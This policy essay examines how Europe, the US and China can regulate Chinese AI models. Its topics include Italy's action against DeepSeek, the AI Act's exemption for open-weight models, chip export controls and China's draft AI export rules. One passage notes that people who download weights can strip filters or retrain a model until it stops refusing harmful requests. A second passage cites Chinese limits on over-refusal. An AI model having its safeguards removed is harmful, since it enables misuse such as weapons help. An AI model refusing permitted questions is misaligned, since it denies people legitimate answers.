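The consumer group Altroconsumo complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, about how DeepSeek handled personal data. On January 28 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected, from where and on what legal basis. They had 20 days to reply, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*.

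The companies behind DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. This argument was weak because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they have no office there. On January 30, 2025, the Garante called the reply completely insufficient, ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation, according to its *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025).

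The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before. Apple and Google have large European businesses, which makes them much easier to influence than a firm in Hangzhou.

The model itself stayed available, and the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen pointed out that anyone could use and modify it freely. A programmer in Turin who ran it on her own computer sent DeepSeek no data, so the order did not affect her.

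DeepSeek later became more cooperative. It had denied operating in Italy, but a year later, in January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after the company made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can make things up.

Italy therefore got DeepSeek's app removed from its app stores within days and eventually obtained a better warning. Neither regulator asked DeepSeek to test its model for dangerous abilities. The AI Act now allows the Commission to request such tests, but DeepSeek still has only a small presence in Europe.

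### Models that anyone can download

A company that keeps a model's weights secret, as OpenAI does with its leading models, can correct the model or switch it off, but a company can't take back weights it has published. On August 13, 2026, DeepSeek released the official version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba released the weights of a flagship model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, according to *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026).

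The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from its documentation duties, and foreign developers of these models don't have to appoint a representative. To qualify, a developer must let people use, change and share the model freely, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. A developer that qualifies still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

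The rationale for the exemption is that an open release already gives people much of the information the documentation would contain. This doesn't hold for the most capable models, because a published file doesn't show whether anyone tested the model or made it safe. The exemption therefore doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and developers of open models above 10^25 operations have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

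张 equates that threshold with about 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. Parameter counts are a poor guide to training compute, which is commonly estimated as six operations times the number of parameters active for each token (a piece of a word) times the number of tokens in the training data.

- DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold.
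- The name of Alibaba's new model indicates 95 billion active parameters. It would cross the threshold at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on 36 trillion, and the same amount would put the new one at about 2 × 10^25.

So DeepSeek's breakthrough model was probably exempt from the Act's strictest duties, while Alibaba's new one probably is not.

Recital 112 of the EU AI Act says early notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to publish, because compliance may be harder to secure afterwards. The Commission can still order a developer to withdraw a published model, and the developer can delete the files from its own pages. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone copy and share it, so other people's copies would remain.

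What a regulator can do after that depends on how people use the model.

| How a European uses the Chinese model | Whom a regulator could pursue | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's app | The developer and the app stores | Most people lose the app quickly |
| Through a European product that calls the developer's servers | The developer and the product's maker | The maker switches to another model |
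| Through a copy on a European company's servers | That company | That copy goes offline, and others stay up |
| Through a copy on their own machine | In practice, nobody | Almost none |

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, advise governments to study in detail how people use these models before making policy. The last row is the hardest to measure because nobody has to report a private copy.

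National regulators would also be partly responsible for pursuing European companies, and they are behind schedule. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for the Act, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement") (高, 2026).

Published weights make it easier for regulators to test a model. The Commission spent two months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos, but it can download and test an open model without permission. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies were already evaluating Chinese open-weight models on their own secure systems in October 2026. If they found something dangerous, they could warn European companies not to use the model, but a warning would not stop criminals from using it.

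Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. OpenAI can add a filter after it discovers a problem, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave the filter out, or train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

### How much hold do American chips give?

Chinese developers can't get as many American chips as they want. AsiaOne reported that US export controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. According to 张, DeepSeek trained its V4 model entirely on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which would make it the first internationally competitive model built without American hardware. This suggests that the controls will constrain Chinese developers less over time, though one model doesn't show that Huawei can supply the whole industry.

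The United States has used its hold over advanced chips to slow Chinese developers down rather than to make them test their models. Adding a safety condition would be awkward because the government would first have to be willing to sell the chips, and many in Washington would rather China had none on any terms.

A testing condition in export licences for data centers outside China would be more practical, because it would also cover Chinese developers that rent American chips in Malaysia. Developers could avoid the condition by training at home on Huawei chips, so it would work only while American chips were clearly better.

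### China's own binding rules

Chinese law binds DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot far more firmly than any foreign rule, and it began binding them before the AI Act bound anyone. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to assess the service's security and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

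Under a 2024 technical standard, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a list of questions it should answer. The first category of unacceptable content is anything contrary to "socialist core values". These scores measure what a chatbot tells the public, not whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

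The filing duty is stricter than the AI Act in that a company must file before it launches, while the EU requires no approval. It is also narrower, because it does not apply to models that a developer uses only internally or to services that it offers only abroad.

China's labelling rules look more like the EU's. Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and the EU's requirement for machine-readable marks followed in August 2026. According to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Chinese regulator penalised apps including ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI that year for breaking the labelling rules. It is hard to say which side influenced the other. China began requiring labels on some synthetic media in January 2023, before the EU had agreed on its AI Act, but the European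 Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act already included a rule on deepfakes.

In September 2026 the regulator also published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mills says extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models. The earlier editions were guidance without penalties, so this one will probably bind developers only where regulators turn it into rules.

Chinese content rules have spread abroad inside AI models, without any foreign government adopting them. When DeepSeek published R1, people in other countries found that it avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or gave the official line, even when they ran it on their own computers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version that it had retrained to answer such questions. The same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons, so any safety training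 that China required would also spread with the weights but would be just as easy to remove.

### Beijing's control over what leaves the country

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft singles out top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). AsiaOne reported that the controls would cover putting a restricted model on servers abroad, but would not cover foreigners' use of it through an app, website or programming interface. Open-source exports would get simplified licences, and anything already public would be exempt.

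The ministry says one purpose of the draft is to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Under Chinese export law, restricted technology can be exported only with a licence. In this respect China's approach is closer to the American order against Anthropic's models in June than to the AI Act.

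Companies must already register certain transfers while the ministry finishes the rules. A social media account affiliated with state television said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also became available for download while the draft was out for comment, so Beijing has not stopped open releases.

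The controls could conflict with European supervision. If the Commission asked Alibaba for the weights of an unpublished model, sending them to Brussels might count as a restricted export, and Alibaba would then need the Chinese government's permission.

A licence for exporting weights could also require a safety test, which would be well timed because nobody outside China would have a copy yet. The Chinese government has not proposed such a test. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Such limits would not make the developers more careful with the models in China.
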